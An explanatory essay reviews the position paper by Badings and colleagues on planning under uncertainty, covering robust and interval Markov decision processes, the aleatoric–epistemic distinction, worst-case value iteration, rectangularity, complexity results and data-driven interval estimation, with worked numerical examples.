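# "Decision-Making Under Uncertainty: Beyond Probabilities" by Badings, Simão, Suilen and Jansen

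## What the article argues and how it sorts uncertainty

Decision-making under uncertainty is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent should choose its actions when it cannot be sure of their outcomes. The standard method assigns a probability to each possible outcome and computes the plan that does best on average. In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) argue that this method leaves out a second kind of uncertainty, about the probabilities themselves, which in practice are usually estimates. They want planners to model this uncertainty separately from the chance events that the probabilities describe.

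The work is a position paper that surveys a field and argues for where it should go, without new experiments. Thom Badings, Thiago Simão, Marnix Suilen and Nils Jansen, all then at Radboud University in the Netherlands, posted it on the preprint server arXiv in March 2023. The *International Journal on Software Tools for Technology Transfer* (STTT) published it online that May. DEUCE, Jansen's grant from the European Research Council, partly funded the work. According to CORDIS's *Verification mechanisms for reinforcement learning*, the EU's public description of the project, DEUCE aims to develop ways of proving that agents trained by trial and error behave safely and correctly, even when knowledge of their environment is imprecise. That background probably explains why the paper emphasizes guarantees over averages.

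### From estimated probabilities to bad plans

The article's argument starts with how probabilities are estimated. To estimate the chance that a radio link loses a message, an engineer will typically count the lost messages in a log and divide by the total. The estimate has statistical error, which is large if the log is short. Planning software then treats the estimate as exact when it optimises a plan.

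How much harm this does depends on how errors build up over a sequence of decisions. A robot that must complete 100 steps, with a 1% chance of failing at each, finishes about 37% of the time. If the true chance of failure is 2%, it finishes about 13% of the time, so an error of one percentage point per step makes the estimated success rate nearly three times the true one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a later survey that shares three authors with this article, makes the same point about models learned from data, where errors can accumulate along a path until the model's predicted value is far from the real one.

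Badings and colleagues write that optimal policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions) are "usually highly sensitive" to small changes in the probabilities, and they cite two works in support.

In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) write only that an optimal policy "might be" highly sensitive to errors in the probabilities, and their numerical results are mixed. In one example, a machine wears out over eight stages, and its owner decides in each period whether to repair it. Goyal and Grand-Clement set the return of the ordinary optimal policy to 100. When they let the probabilities shift by up to 0.07 in the most harmful direction, the return fell to 92.21 or 88.56, depending on how they allowed the errors to combine.

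That is a real loss, but planning for it helped very little. Under the first way of combining errors, the policy that guards against the worst case was identical to the ordinary one. Under the second, with shifts of up to 0.09, it raised the worst case from 85.46 to 86.62 but lost about two points if the estimates were right.

So this example doesn't justify the word "usually", but the argument holds without it. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) claims only that the value of a policy depends on the probabilities in a complicated way, so it is unclear whether a policy that does well on the estimates will do well on other probabilities, even close ones. For a safety-critical system, that doubt is enough to support the argument. Badings and colleagues conclude that such systems need models that represent the possible error, so that an engineer can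 check a decision against all of it.

### The models

The basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Badings and colleagues define as a tuple $(S, s_i, A, P)$. Here $S$ is a set of states, $s_i$ is the initial state, $A$ is a set of actions, and $P : S \times A \to Distr(S)$ is a transition function that gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. For the ageing machine, the states are the stages of wear plus two kinds of repair, and the actions are "repair" and "do nothing". The model is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

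A policy is, in general, a function $\pi : (S \times A)^* \times S \to Distr(A)$ that maps the states and actions so far to a distribution over actions, so it can use memory and randomise. The simplest policies do neither and map each state to one action.

A planner also needs a goal. One option is to attach a reward $r_t$ to each time step and add the rewards up with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The sum is the return, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

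$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t, \qquad \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[G].$$

In the machine example a working period earns 20 and $\gamma$ is 0.8, so a working period three steps ahead contributes about 10.

The paper concentrates on a different sort of goal, which engineers write in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Its main example is the reach-avoid goal: get to a set of target states $T$ without first entering a set of bad states $B$. A robot might have to reach its charger without falling down the stairs. The planner then maximises a probability:

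$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{P}_\pi[\neg B \; \mathsf{U} \; T],$$

where $\neg B \; \mathsf{U} \; T$ reads "not $B$ until $T$". For an ordinary MDP, algorithms can find the policy with the best expected reward, or the best chance of reaching a target, in polynomial time, so the computation stays manageable as the model grows.

Two extensions make the model more realistic but much harder to solve. The first, the partially observable MDP (POMDP), is for agents that cannot see the state directly. It adds a set of observations $Z$ and a function $O : S \times A \to Distr(Z)$ that gives the probability of each observation. The agent can summarise its history in a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Suppose a robot starts with a 50% belief that there is an obstacle, and its sensor is right 80% of the time. One positive reading raises that belief to 80%, and a second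 raises it to 94%.

Partial observability also changes which policies work. Badings and colleagues give an example in which two states look identical to the agent but require opposite actions. A memoryless agent that always responds to them the same way can get stuck, while one that picks between the two actions at random will eventually reach its target with probability 1. Finding the best policy for a POMDP is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can do it for every case.

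The second extension adds an opponent. In a two-player stochastic game, each state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there. Software exists for solving these games. If the players also cannot see the full state, the game becomes a partially observable stochastic game, and realistic versions were still largely intractable when the paper appeared.

A diagram near the start of the paper arranges all these models as one family. Adversarial behaviour increases from left to right, and the outer columns hold the partially observable models. The bottom row, the paper's main subject, holds versions in which the probabilities themselves are uncertain. Each arrow leads to a model that adds either an opponent, a hidden state, or uncertainty about the probabilities. The partially observable stochastic game with uncertain probabilities, in a corner of the bottom row, combines all three. In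 2023 the authors knew of no prior work on it.

### Chance, ignorance and the mixture of the two

The top row already includes uncertainty, and Badings and colleagues justify adding another row with a distinction common in statistics and engineering. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the system itself. A self-driving car that accelerates repeatedly with the same force will not reach exactly the same speed each time, because of small effects that nobody can track accurately enough. A probability distribution over speeds describes this well, and the transition probabilities of an MDP are distributions of this kind. More data will not realistically remove the spread, though Badings and colleagues admit that what counts as realistic "may boil down to a philosophical debate".

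Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge. Suppose the engineers know only that the car's mass lies between 950 and 1050 kg. This matters because the same force gives the lightest possible car about 10% more acceleration than the heaviest. The mass isn't random, though. It has a single fixed value, and weighing the car accurately would remove the uncertainty.

The mixed case matters most for the rest of the paper. The engineers know that the outcome is random, but they know the probabilities only to within some range. For example, the chance that the car stops before a junction might be between 0.90 and 0.97, depending on its mass. Test drives can narrow that range, but the outcome will still be random. The paper's main model for this case is the robust MDP, which replaces each exact distribution with a set of possible ones.

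The robot's belief accounts for uncertainty about the obstacle but not about the sensor's accuracy, which the calculation assumed to be 80%. If the true accuracy is 60%, two positive readings justify a belief of only 69%, so the robot's 94% is badly overconfident.

### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian would say that none of this requires going beyond probabilities, because ignorance can be modelled with another probability distribution. If the engineers don't know the mass, they can put a prior on it, which is a probability distribution that expresses what they believe before seeing more data. They can then average over the prior and update it as evidence comes in.

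Badings and colleagues accept a probabilistic treatment of the mass when a prior is available. They write that there is "no logical justification" for one when nobody has information about which masses are more likely, and in that case they recommend a plan that works for every mass in the range.

This seems too strong as a claim about logic. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) describes averaging over subjective beliefs as a principled way to decide, and lists minimising the worst case as an alternative. Averaging belongs to a tradition that goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, in which a prior represents what the decision-maker believes and doesn't require data on how often each mass has occurred.

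A better argument for the paper's position is that ignorance does not determine a prior. Treating every mass as equally likely seems neutral, and so does treating every acceleration as equally likely, but the two give different priors. Nothing in the evidence supports choosing one over the other, and the choice matters more as the range of possible masses widens. For the car, switching from the first prior to the second only moves the median mass from 1000 kg to about 997.5 kg. For a truck that might weigh anything from 10 to 40 tonnes, it moves the median from 25 tonnes to 16.

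Averages can also hide failures that safety engineers worry about. Suppose a braking controller works up to 1040 kg and fails above that. If all possible masses are equally likely, it has a 90% chance of working. If the remaining 10% came from patches of ice, the car would fail on roughly one run in ten. But the failures depend on the car's mass, which is the same on every run, so a given car either never fails or always fails. A careful Bayesian can represent this difference by keeping the distribution over masses separate from the distribution over runs. Even so, a policy chosen for its good average is not guaranteed to work for a car of 1045 kg.

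Such a promise has a price. A plan that must work at 1050 kg may be needlessly timid if nearly every car weighs 980, and Suilen and colleagues warn that ignoring known likelihoods can make the results overly conservative. I would be the wrong tool

 [read: "It would be the wrong tool"] for a manufacturer that has already weighed ten thousand such cars.

### Does the split hold up?

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, one of the paper's sources for the distinction, illustrate it with a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may give 20% as a best guess from thin data. A single probability does not separate the two situations. The distinction has critics, however, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves note that for an agent forced to decide, the source of its uncertainty might be irrelevant.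 That is right for a single bet on rain, but less true of an agent that acts many times, because it can use some early actions to learn, and learning helps only if there is something it doesn't yet know.

Bickford Smith and colleagues are harsher. They call the split incoherent as machine-learning researchers use it, because two words have to cover too many quantities. A popular formula divides the uncertainty of a prediction $z$ from a model with unknown parameters $\theta$ like this:

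$$\underbrace{H[p(z)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(z \mid \theta)]\big]}_{\text{"aleatoric"}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{EIG}_\theta}_{\text{"epistemic"}}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and $\mathrm{EIG}_\theta$ is the expected information gain about $\theta$ from seeing $z$, under the model. A flip of a coin known to be fair has one bit of total uncertainty, all of it aleatoric. The total is also one bit if the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, but then all of it is epistemic.

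With limited data, the middle term is only the model's estimate of the randomness that would remain after unlimited data. Reading it as the randomness itself causes trouble, because the estimate can be far off even in very simple settings, as Bickford Smith and colleagues show. They prefer to start from a decision and its loss, measure uncertainty as the loss the agent expects when it acts as well as its beliefs allow, and ask how far new data would reduce that loss.

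Much of this criticism does not apply to Badings and colleagues. They say which quantity in the model is unknown, such as a mass or a transition probability, and give a range for it, rather than splitting one number into two. But one part does apply. In the alternative account, how much uncertainty is reducible depends on how the agent gathers data and learns from them, so "reducible" does not describe the uncertainty alone. The same problem arises when Badings and colleagues discuss agents that must learn from a fixed data set. They write that uncertainty is then irreducible beyond a certain point, although they define ignorance as the kind of uncertainty that more data can reduce.

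The type of uncertainty does not dictate the mathematics. The paper allows a planner to put a prior over an unknown mass, or to treat random wind as a bounded range and guard against every value in it. It also notes that a planner can turn a finite list of candidate MDPs into a single POMDP by making the identity of the true model part of the hidden state. A belief over that state then also covers uncertainty about the model.

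By 2024 the authors themselves no longer tied uncertainty sets so closely to epistemic uncertainty. Suilen and colleagues stress that the uncertainty set of a robust MDP "is not necessarily epistemic", and that whether more data would shrink it is a further assumption about the application. Engineers also use such sets to simplify a large model, for instance by merging many states into one and using a range of probabilities to cover their differences. More data would not narrow such a range, but a planner can guard against it in the same way.

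## Planning against a set of probabilities

In a robust MDP, which Badings and colleagues call an uncertain MDP, the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ contains every transition function that the model allows. The planner doesn't know which member of the set is correct, so it looks for the policy that does best when the probabilities are as bad as the set allows:

$$\arg\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}^{P}_\pi[G].$$

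For a reach-avoid goal, the probability of success replaces the expected return. Researchers usually describe the minimisation as the move of an imagined opponent, called nature, who sees the policy and then picks the worst probabilities for it. If the true probabilities lie anywhere in the set, the agent's expected return is at least the value the planner computed. Grand-Clément traces the idea to a 1973 paper, though much of the current theory comes from two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

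The most common version is the interval MDP, which gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound. The probabilities can take any values within these bounds as long as they sum to 1 for each state and action. Other models put a single error margin around a whole distribution. An $L_1$ set, for example, limits the sum of the absolute differences from the estimated probabilities.

### Robust value iteration

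Value iteration, a standard method for ordinary MDPs, starts with a guess at how much each state is worth and improves it in rounds. In each round it scores every action by the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that might come next. The state then takes the score of its best action. The robust version lets nature choose the distribution before the planner takes the average:

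$$V^{(n+1)}(s) = \max_{a} \Big\{ R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V^{(n)}(s') \Big\}.$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of distributions the model allows there. To compute the chance of reaching a target instead, the planner drops the rewards and the discount factor and fixes the target's value at 1.

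Grand-Clément shows that, with discounting, each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, just as in an ordinary MDP. Cutting the error to under 1% of its initial size therefore takes at most 21 rounds if $\gamma$ is 0.8 and at most 459 if $\gamma$ is 0.99.

Each round contains one minimisation for every state and action, so the method is practical only if those are fast. For interval MDPs they are. Suilen and colleagues give an algorithm that needs little more than sorting:

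1. Sort the possible next states by their current value, lowest first.
2. Give every state its lower bound. The probability still left to assign is the budget.
3. Go through the list from the start, raising each state to its upper bound and subtracting the increase from the budget.
4. When the budget can't cover a full increase, give that state whatever remains and leave all later states at their lower bounds.

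To find the worst case, the planner sorts the states from lowest to highest value and gives each in turn as much probability as the set allows. In any distribution with a higher expected value, nature could still move some probability from a better state to a worse one. The values change between rounds, so the planner has to sort the states again each time. Sorting from highest to lowest gives the best case instead.

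In an example from Badings and colleagues, an action leads to state $s_1$ with a probability in $[0.5, 0.8]$ and to one other state with a probability in $[0.2, 0.4]$. Suppose that $s_1$ is worth 10 and the other state 0. The lower bounds sum to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to distribute. In the worst case, the other state's probability rises from 0.2 to its upper bound of 0.4, and the remaining 0.1 goes to $s_1$. The probability of reaching $s_1$ is then 0.6, and the action is worth 6. It cannot fall to its lower bound of 0.5, because the other state's probability cannot exceed 0.4. In the best case, the full 0.3 goes to $s_1$, which raises its probability to 0.8 and the action's value to 8.

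Suppose there is also a safe action that is always worth 6.5. A planner that uses a point estimate of 0.7 values the risky action at 7 and takes it. An optimistic planner, which values it at 8, does the same. A worst-case planner values the risky action at 6, so it takes the safe one. All three planners have the same model and differ only in how they treat the interval.

### A known graph

The method assumes, among other things, that the possible transitions are known, even if their probabilities aren't. Every transition function in the uncertainty set must therefore have the same graph. In an interval MDP, a transition with a positive upper bound must also have a positive lower bound.

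Suppose a robot keeps trying to open a jammed door, and each attempt works with a probability between 0.01 and 0.1. The robot will eventually get through with probability 1, whatever nature picks. If the lower bound drops slightly, so that the interval is $[0, 0.1]$, nature can pick 0, and the worst-case probability of ever getting through falls from 1 to 0.

Algorithms for reachability often begin by analysing the graph to find states from which the agent might never reach its target. This analysis is valid for the whole set only if the graph is fixed. Algorithms for discounted rewards don't need this step. For interval MDPs, Suilen and colleagues also point to methods that don't require a fixed graph. These methods come from statistical model checking, which verifies systems by sampling them.

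### Rectangularity

The robust update lets nature solve a separate problem at each state and action. This is valid only if the separate solutions together form one member of the uncertainty set, which rectangularity ensures. Suilen and colleagues illustrate rectangularity with a small model in which the agent chooses between actions $a$ and $b$ in state $s_0$ and has only one action in state $s_2$. Nature chooses the probabilities of moving from $s_0$ to $s_1$ under $a$, from $s_0$ to $s_1$ under $b$, and from $s_2$ back to $s_0$. The table shows three uncertainty sets for this model and the kind of policy the agent may need for each, assuming that rewards are discounted and nature chooses once at the start.

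| Set | $s_0$ to $s_1$ under $a$ | $s_0$ to $s_1$ under $b$ | $s_2$ to $s_0$ | Type | Best policy may need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{U}_1$ | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | $(s,a)$-rectangular | neither memory nor randomness |
| $\mathcal{U}_2$ | $x$, from 0.1 to 0.4 | $2x$ | 0.1 to 0.9 | $s$-rectangular | randomness |
| $\mathcal{U}_3$ | $x$, from 0.1 to 0.4 | $2x$ | $x$ | non-rectangular | memory and randomness |

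In $\mathcal{U}_1$, nature's choice for one action doesn't restrict its choice for another. In $\mathcal{U}_2$, the two actions in $s_0$ share the unknown $x$, but the states are still independent. In $\mathcal{U}_3$, nature's choice at $s_0$ also fixes its choice at $s_2$.

Randomness helps in the $s$-rectangular case because nature has to use one value of $x$ for both actions. In another example from the survey, one outcome is worth 50 and the other 100. Action $a$ leads to the poor outcome with probability $x$, and $b$ leads to the good outcome with probability $x$, where $x$ is between 0.1 and 0.9. If the agent always takes $a$, nature sets $x$ to 0.9 and the agent's expected value is 55. If it always takes $b$, nature sets $x$ to 0.1 and the expected value is also 55. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the actions, its expected value is 75 whatever $x$ is. This works only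 if nature has to choose $x$ before it sees how the coin lands. Otherwise, nature can always limit the agent's expected value to 55.

Many real unknowns are not rectangular. The mass of the car in the previous section affects every acceleration and every stop, but a rectangular model would allow a heavy car at one junction and a light one at the next. The guarantee remains valid because the larger set still contains every car that could exist. It may be much weaker than necessary, though, because it must also cover combinations that no single car could produce.

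Planners accept this because the alternative is hard to compute. For general convex sets, Grand-Clément gives a proof that even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every case. The proof takes the problem of deciding whether a route through a network can visit all $n$ places once and return to the start, and turns it into a robust MDP. The agent has no choices and earns 1 whenever it is at the start. Nature picks the probabilities of moving along each link, but the probabilities *into* each place must also sum to 1, which ties the states together. Later rewards count for less, so nature minimizes the agent's return by delaying each visit to the start for as long as possible. It can reduce that return to $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ exactly when the network contains a full tour, so a method for computing the worst case would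 also solve the route problem.

Grand-Clément also proves that, for closed, convex uncertainty sets, the robust update gives the correct value for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions only if the set is $s$-rectangular. A non-rectangular set may still be manageable for particular rewards.

### Choosing once or at every step

The model must also specify how often nature chooses. Under static uncertainty, nature picks the probabilities once and uses the same ones every time the agent returns to a state. Under dynamic uncertainty, it can pick again on every visit. An unknown mass is static, while gusts of wind are closer to dynamic. Badings and colleagues are assuming static uncertainty when they refer to one true but unknown MDP inside the set.

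For $(s,a)$-rectangular sets, including interval MDPs, the two readings give the same worst-case value. Suilen and colleagues credit this result to Iyengar and state it for policies that depend only on the current state. The values match because, once the agent commits to such a policy, nature faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are the distributions it can pick. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that makes the same choice on every visit to a state, so nature gains nothing from picking a different distribution on a later visit.

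Outside that case the difference can be large. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions leads to a good state with a reward of 1, and the other leads to a bad state with a reward of 0. The agent doesn't know in advance which action is which, and after each choice it returns to the start and chooses again. The discount factor is 0.9. If nature assigns the actions once, the agent can pick at random the first time, see what happens and choose correctly from then on, which guarantees an expected return of 4.29. If nature can swap the actions on every visit, the first result doesn't help the agent predict the next, and the agent can guarantee only 2.37 by tossing a coin each time.

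An $(s,a)$-rectangular model of the same problem would guarantee nothing, because nature could make both actions lead to the bad state. The model would leave out the only thing the agent knows for certain, that one of the actions is good.

### Is the problem solvable in polynomial time?

Badings and colleagues write that robust MDPs with convex, rectangular uncertainty sets can be solved in polynomial time, both for expected return and for simple reachability. They cite a 2013 paper by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem. Work from 2026 shows that their claim is too strong as a general statement about exact solutions.

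Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, points out that the earlier polynomial bounds are for approximate solutions and treat both the precision and the discount factor as constants. Fixing the discount factor leaves out its effect on running time, because the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Writing $\gamma = 1 - 2^{-50}$ takes only about 50 binary digits, but $1/(1-\gamma)$ is then about $10^{15}$. A method whose running time grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$ is therefore not polynomial in the size of its input.

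Linear programming avoids the problem for ordinary MDPs because it finds the exact optimum in polynomial time for any discount factor. The natural counterpart of this linear program for robust MDPs is not convex, so the same approach fails.

Pérez studies the exact question of whether some policy can guarantee at least a given discounted return when linear inequalities describe the uncertainty sets, as they do in interval MDPs. For $(s,a)$-rectangular sets, an algorithm can compute the exact worst case of a fixed, non-random policy in polynomial time. This puts the question in NP, meaning that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but it doesn't give a fast way to find the policy. For $s$-rectangular sets, where the policy may have to randomise, Pérez proves only that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to answer the question.

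Robust policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, finds an exact optimum in polynomial time for Pérez's $(s,a)$-rectangular sets if the discount factor is fixed. In *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger bound for interval MDPs that allow the same error on every probability at a given state and action. Their bound on the number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. Behzadian and colleagues had claimed a polynomial bound for such sets in 2021, but Asadi and colleagues call that claim an oversight. The claim relied on translating the robust MDP into a game with one action for each corner of the uncertainty set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially.

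When the discount factor is part of the input, the exact question is likely to be difficult. Pérez shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve parity games in polynomial time, which researchers have tried and failed to do for decades. In a parity game, two players move a token around a graph of numbered nodes forever, and the winner depends on whether the highest number that keeps recurring is odd or even. The connection is unsurprising because a robust MDP is already a game between the agent and nature. However, parity games are probably not NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for both problems remains possible.

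This doesn't quite refute the article, because Pérez's construction lets nature set probabilities to 0, which the assumption of a known graph forbids. But replacing the zeros with tiny positive bounds would barely change the values, so the difficulty probably remains. Both 2026 papers also concern discounted rewards, whereas the article concentrates on reachability, which has no discount factor. A safer claim would be that planners can *approximate* the discounted value in polynomial time when the precision and the discount factor are fixed. Such an approximation is enough for most engineering purposes.

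### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

A more practical objection is that nature is not really an opponent. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a drone flying in uncertain wind, where the wind doesn't depend on the drone's control policy. A plan that considers only the worst conditions can be too cautious, and it can also perform needlessly badly in other conditions because it ignores them.

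The paper's two-state example shows how a planner that considers only the worst case can return the weaker of two policies. The agent starts in a state with reward 0 and tries to reach a state with reward 1. Action $a_1$ gets it there with probability $\xi$ and action $a_2$ with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is 0 and neither action reaches the second state, so both have the same max-min value and the planner could choose either. But $a_2$ is better for every other value of $\xi$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\xi$ at 0.25, always choosing $a_2$ has an expected return of 4.5, against about 2.9 for $a_1$.

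Abate and colleagues therefore look for a policy that is optimal in the worst case and that no other policy strictly dominates. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every transition function in the set and better under at least one. They prove that such an undominated optimal policy always exists for the $s$-rectangular sets they study, and their algorithm finds one with little more computation than ordinary robust value iteration. This policy keeps the full worst-case guarantee, so there is little reason not to use it.

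However, the new test only breaks ties, and much of the objection is about cases without a tie. In the interval example, the safe action, worth 6.5, is the only optimal one in the worst case, so the new test selects it too. Yet the risky action is better whenever the chance of reaching $s_1$ is above 0.65, which covers most of the possible range from 0.6 to 0.8. The safe action can yield up to 1.5 less than the better choice, while the risky one yields at most 0.5 less. Someone who wanted to limit regret would choose the risky action. The max-min planner will do so only if better data raise the worst-case probability above 0.65, so its caution depends heavily on how narrow the engineers can make the set.

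## Where the sets come from: data, continuous systems and reinforcement learning

When engineers estimate the intervals of an interval MDP from data, the width depends mainly on how many observations they have.

### Intervals from data

Suppose an engineer's log for a radio link shows $k$ losses in $N$ messages, which gives an estimated loss rate of $\hat p = k/N$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits the chance that this estimate is far from the true rate $p$:

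$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The engineer picks an acceptable chance of error $\delta$, sets the right-hand side equal to it and solves for $\varepsilon$, which is half the width of the interval:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, the half-width is about 0.136 after 100 messages and 0.0136 after 10,000, so making the interval ten times narrower takes a hundred times as much data.

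Researchers call such an interval probably approximately correct (PAC). The 5% reflects the randomness of the sample. If many engineers each collected a new log and did the same calculation, at least 95% of them would get an interval that contains the true loss rate, but no engineer could tell from the log alone whether theirs did.

The worst-case guarantee requires every interval in the model to contain its true probability. The usual way to ensure this is to divide $\delta$ among the transitions, because the chance that at least one interval fails is no more than the sum of the separate chances. With 50 transitions, each gets an error rate of 0.001, and the half-width at 100 observations grows from 0.136 to 0.195. Even with 50,000 transitions it would be only 0.269, because $\delta$ is inside a logarithm. The true MDP then lies in the uncertainty set with probability at least 95%, so the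 worst-case guarantee holds with at least that probability. This remains true when the planner chose the policy using the same data, because the guarantee covers all policies simultaneously.

Badings and colleagues note that Hoeffding's inequality is usually very conservative. One reason is that the width of its interval does not depend on the estimate. If none of 100 messages is lost, the inequality gives an upper bound of 0.136 on the loss rate. The Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution, gives 0.036 for the same data and $\delta$.

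### When the probabilities change

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent samples from one fixed distribution. Suppose the radio link loses 1% of its first 9,000 messages, then its antenna is damaged and it loses 10% of the next 1,000. The log contains 190 losses in 10,000 messages, so the interval runs from about 0.5% to 3.3%, even though the current loss rate is 10%. The interval is narrow because the log is long, but most of the log predates the damage.

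Adapting to such changes is the fifth of the article's six challenges. One option is a sliding window, which discards old data. With a window of 100 messages, the estimate would quickly reflect the damaged antenna, but the interval's half-width would always be 0.136.

The newer option that Badings and colleagues recommend is linearly updating intervals, which Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, applied to MDPs. The method starts with a prior interval $[\underline p, \overline p]$ and a prior strength $n$, which is the number of observations that the prior counts for. After $k$ losses in $N$ new messages, the bounds become

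$$\underline p' = \frac{n\,\underline p + k}{n+N}, \qquad \overline p' = \frac{n\,\overline p + k}{n+N}.$$

The method keeps a low and a high value of $n$, and adds $N$ to both after each update. It normally uses the high value, but switches to the low one if the new data fall outside the old interval, which gives the old interval less weight.

With the paper's default settings, the prior runs from 0.0001 to 0.9999 and the strengths are 5 and 10. One loss in 100 messages gives an interval from 0.009 to 0.100. If the next 100 messages include 20 losses, the interval becomes 0.102 to 0.149. It moves toward the new loss rate slowly because the strengths are now 105 and 110, so the old data still count for about half. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap the strengths when the environment may change. With a cap of 10 on the lower strength, the second update gives an interval from 0.183 to 0.191.

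That interval is too narrow. If the true loss rate is 20%, the share of losses in 100 messages typically varies by about four percentage points, so 100 messages aren't enough to determine the rate to within one point. Even without a cap, the width shrinks roughly as $1/N$, while sampling error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$. The intervals converge to the true probability if nothing changes, but with a lot of data they will usually exclude it by a small margin. Badings and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee.

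The 2022 experiments tested whether the method works anyway. It alternates between computing a robust policy and collecting more data with an optimistic one, so a user can stop at any time and use the latest robust policy. Suilen and colleagues compared it with point estimates, PAC intervals and a modified version of UCRL2, an established learning algorithm. They used six small environments, including a 30-state chain, a grid world with traps and two betting games, and repeated each experiment 100 times.

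Linearly updating intervals found an optimal policy first in every environment, although PAC intervals were about as good on the chain and the grid. On the chain, all three interval methods chose wrong actions at some point because of bad estimates. The linear and PAC methods recovered within about 100 runs, while UCRL2 needed more than 100,000. In the betting game with a 20% chance of winning, only the point estimates led to bad bets, and recovery took almost 10,000 runs. The point estimates also often overestimated the policy's performance, which the interval methods seldom did.

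To test adaptation, the researchers swapped the chain's probabilities partway through, so that the best action became the worst. Only linearly updating intervals found the optimal policy both before and after the swap, and lower caps made them adapt faster. A motor that slowly loses power, one of the article's examples, would be a harder test, because a sudden, complete swap is easy to notice.

The comparison with PAC intervals also needs some caution, because the paper's formula divides the half-width by the number of transitions when it should divide the error rate. For the grid world, with 1,450 transitions, an error rate of 0.01 and 100 observations of an action, the correct half-width is 0.25, but the printed formula gives about 0.0001. The mistake may be only in the text. If the code also contains it, the PAC intervals in the experiments were close to point estimates.

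*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) later used the method, describing the resulting intervals as tighter in practice but not guaranteed to contain the true MDP. Its experiments set the prior strength to 0. Taken literally, this makes both bounds equal to $k/N$, which reduces the interval to a single point.

Badings and colleagues ask how often an agent must see something unlikely before it concludes that the environment has changed. The answer depends on how many false alarms the user can accept. If the radio link still lost at most 3.3% of its messages, three losses in a row would happen by chance about once in 28,000 messages, and four in a row about once in 840,000. On a busy link, an alarm after three losses would often be false.

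### From a continuous system to an interval MDP

An MDP has a finite list of states, but the position and speed of a drone are continuous. In the article's main example, a drone flies along a straight line in random wind, and its mass $m$ is unknown. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, work the example out in full for a mass between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. If $p$ is the position, $v$ the speed, $u$ the force and $\tau$ the length of a time step, then

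$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \tau v_k + \frac{\tau^2}{2m}u_k + \text{noise}, \qquad v_{k+1} = \Big(1 - \frac{0.1\,\tau}{m}\Big)v_k + \frac{\tau}{m}u_k + \text{noise}.$$

The same push changes the speed of the lightest possible drone by 1.67 times as much as that of the heaviest. The researchers turn this model into an interval MDP in four steps:

1. Divide the range of positions and speeds into rectangular regions. Each region becomes a state, and one extra state covers everything outside.
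2. Define each action by a target area for the next time step. The action is available in a region only if a 1 kg drone with no wind could hit the target from every point in that region.
3. Draw many samples of the noise. For each sample, compute a box that contains every position and speed the drone could have next, whatever its mass and wherever in the region it started.
4. For each possible next region, count the boxes that lie entirely inside it and the boxes that at least touch it. These two shares, with a margin for sampling error, give the lower and upper bounds.

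Suppose that 600 of 1,000 boxes lie inside a region and another 250 straddle its edge. Without the margin, the interval is 0.60 to 0.85. More noise samples would shrink the margin but not the gap between these bounds, which comes from not knowing the drone's mass and from treating a whole region as one state. The engineers could narrow the gap by weighing the drone.

A standard solver then finds the policy with the best worst-case performance. In flight, the controller looks up the action for the drone's current region and calculates the force that would take a 1 kg drone to the target.

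The guarantee holds for the real drone because, if the sampling margins are right, the intervals contain the true probabilities of landing in each next region, for any mass in the range and any starting point in a region. Nature could therefore choose these same probabilities in the interval MDP. The policy's value there assumes nature's worst choice, so the real drone succeeds at least as often. As with the car, nature can also change the mass from one step to the next, so the bound may be well below the real success rate.

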